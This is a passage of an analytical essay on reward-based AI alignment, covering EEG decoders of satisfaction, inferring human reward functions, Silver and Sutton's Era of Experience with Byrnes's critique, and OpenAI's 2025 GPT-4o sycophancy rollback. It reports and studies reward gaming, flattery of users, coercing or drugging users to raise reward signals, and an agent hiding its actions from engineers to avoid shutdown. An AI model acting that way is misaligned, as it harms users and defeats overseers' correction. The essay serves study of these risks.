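The accuracy figure makes the method look slightly better than it is. Zhang and colleagues asked for each rating twice and discarded the trials in which people changed their minds. This gives cleaner labels, but people who change their minds are a large part of the problem an assistant faces. The researchers also used the EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the volunteer pressed a button. The system could not locate that window for someone who cannot press a button, and anyone who can press one doesn't need the decoder, because it can at best agree with the rating they give.

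Even a system that only chooses what to show can exploit a decoder's mistakes if it keeps trying. Suppose the generator cannot draw what the user has in mind, so every image disappoints her, and the decoder misreads disappointment as satisfaction one time in five. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts one of the first five images is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. (This calculation is not from Zhang and colleagues.) The system would stop at that image and record a satisfied user, without any intent to deceive.

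### Could anyone measure the reward function itself?

A better decoder of satisfaction would still not reveal a person's innate reward function, which is what Butlin wants an assistant to serve. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) consider how scientists might work out that function. They suggest building its useful parts into AI systems as the systems' own motives and leaving out others, such as aggression and the pursuit of power, rather than having an AI maximise anyone's reward.

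They describe three methods. One is to trace the wiring that produces reward in animals such as flies and mice, whose circuits researchers can map in detail. Another is to calculate reward from prediction errors measured in the dopamine system. The third, inverse reinforcement learning, infers reward from behaviour, and they suggest combining it with brain data.

The calculation from prediction errors looks simple. Rearranging the equation for δ gives:

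r_{t+1} = δ_t + V(s_t) − γV(s_{t+1})

Suppose a child bites into a bun, her dopamine neurons register an error of +2, and nothing of value follows. If she was expecting 8, the bun was worth 10 to her. If she was expecting nothing, it was worth 2. To work out the reward from the burst, a researcher also has to know what she expected, which is no easier to observe than the reward. Mineault and colleagues, who don't use this example, add that dopamine signals vary across the brain, depend on the animal's internal state and change over time. And if Jeong and colleagues are right that dopamine does not encode the error δ, the reward can't be calculated this way at all.

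Reward is hard to infer from behaviour because many reward functions can explain the same choices. The usual methods also assume that people choose rationally, and they work only when the number of possible situations is small. Brain data might narrow the possibilities, but Mineault and colleagues found that few researchers had tried this. Most studies that infer reward from behaviour work out the reward function and then compare it with brain activity.

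The largest gap in knowledge is about what people find rewarding apart from food and drink. Mineault and colleagues say that scientists poorly understand the rewards of affection, recognition and parental care. Most experiments on people use tasks such as gambling, which isolate one mechanism and reveal little about the others. Mineault and colleagues also note that reward functions change over a person's life, which is another reason to doubt that each person has a single fixed one.

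Songbirds are the best example so far of a brain learning a standard from another individual and then rewarding itself for meeting it. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and then practises. Its dopamine neurons fire more when its singing matches that memory better than expected, and less when the match is worse than expected. If people do something similar with the standards of parents and teachers, any list of innate rewards would leave out much of what rewards them, and Butlin's distinction between innate and learned reward would be harder to draw in practice.

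### The Era of Experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, propose using signals already measured in the world as reward, rather than signals from the brain. In their chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that future AI agents will learn mostly from the results of their own actions instead of from human writing. They list dozens of signals that could serve as reward, including profit, exam results, hunger, "likes", and pleasure and pain. Byrnes quotes their passage on reward at length in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

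An agent that pursued just one of these would be little use as an assistant, so they add a second level. If a user asks for help getting fitter, a neural network chooses a mixture of signals for the agent to increase, such as her heart rate, sleep time and step count. The user also reports how satisfied she is, and the network adjusts the mixture to increase her satisfaction, so a small amount of human feedback would guide a lot of the agent's learning.

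They want even the human feedback to concern results. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* gives their examples of how a cake tastes and how a person feels after a workout. Someone who has eaten the cake can judge it better than someone who has read the recipe. But the taste of a cake is a measure of enjoyment, while how a person feels after a workout is closer to a judgment on the whole experience, including the unpleasant part. Hunger and "likes" are nearer to impulse. Under the plan, the network learns which of these to use from the person's reported satisfaction.

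Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way, but he thinks the plan would end in disaster. A capable agent rewarded for the user's heart rate and steps could force her to exercise endlessly, or take her step counter and attach it to a paint shaker. If it were also rewarded for her sleep, it could drug her.

Silver answered in a podcast that people would object, and that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being would detect their distress and choose a different mixture of signals. Byrnes replies that the agent could force or modify people to produce signs of happiness. Yudkowsky raised a similar objection to Hibbard's plan for machines that learn from smiles. Byrnes also argues that letting the network choose among a hundred signals does not help if a powerful agent could exploit every mixture of them.

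Silver's answer is good only while the agent cannot control what people report. Once it can, Byrnes has the better argument, because nothing in Silver and Sutton's passage would make an honest complaint worth more to the agent than a forced smile. Silver says that he does not claim to have the answers and that the plan needs an enormous amount of research.

Byrnes's own theory makes his forecast less certain than his examples suggest. As he argued about people, a learner that plans ahead pursues what it has come to value, which can differ from its reward. His new example is an alcoholic who takes disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, because he wants to stop doing what his brain rewards. An AI trained on signs of happiness might likewise come to pursue something else. Byrnes accepts this but isn't reassured, because nobody would know in advance what the AI would pursue. He says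 that the two kinds of error could cancel out in theory, but that nobody has given a reason to expect it.

He also concedes that engineers can manage such problems today by training an agent, watching what it does, switching it off if it does the wrong thing, and changing the reward. He expects this to work until an agent can plan well enough to foresee the engineers' intervention and hide what it is doing.

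### Thumbs-up as reward

In April 2025 OpenAI went through that cycle with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. It updated the underlying model, GPT-4o, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

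OpenAI trains such a model by having it write replies, scoring them on several reward signals, and making high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

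An extra signal can change which reply scores higher overall. Suppose a user asks the chatbot what it thinks of her business plan. In this example, whose numbers are not OpenAI's, an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.6 on predicted thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.8 and 0.9.

| Weight on thumbs | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
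| 1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The main signal favours the honest reply in every row, but the flattering reply gets the higher combined score once the weight on thumbs ratings passes two thirds. This can happen without anyone rewarding flattery on purpose.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the flattery. Its automatic tests looked good, but none of them measured flattery. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies and how they used the product. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the measurements over the testers and launched it. It now calls this the wrong decision and has promised to block a launch over such doubts even when the measurements look good.

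The buttons record people's immediate approval. A woman who says she is about to leave her job to sell candles may well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that calls her brave, but the button does not record whether she still thinks it was a good reply a month later. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces on the company's forum, OpenAI similarly concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Usage figures are an even worse measure of considered approval, because someone who comes back every night to have her anger confirmed counts as an enthusiastic user.

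OpenAI withdrew the model partly because of users' feedback after the launch and partly to enforce its own published rules, which discourage flattery. The defence that people liked the model and OpenAI overruled them is therefore only partly right. The same people, or at least similar people, seem to have judged the model differently once far more of them had used it in earnest.

The ratings also came from many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users and acknowledges that one default personality cannot suit them all. Someone who hates flattery would have received it because others rewarded it. An assistant that served each user's reward separately would avoid this fault, but it would still flatter people who enjoy flattery.

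OpenAI does not say how the replies affected anyone. Encouraging a person's anger can change that person, so the model did more than choose what to show. But OpenAI describes training on ratings of replies to prompts, and nothing in its account suggests that the model learned to make people easier to please over weeks or months. The model learned to give agreeable replies because they scored well, which takes no planning. The case therefore supports Byrnes's weaker claim, that training on approval can produce something other than what people want, but does not test the claim about deliberate manipulation.

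OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. It could act this quickly because the model did nothing to prevent it and the flattery was obvious within two days. An assistant that gradually persuaded a mother to give up her time with her children, with her approval at each step, would probably get good ratings throughout, and two days of monitoring would not catch it.
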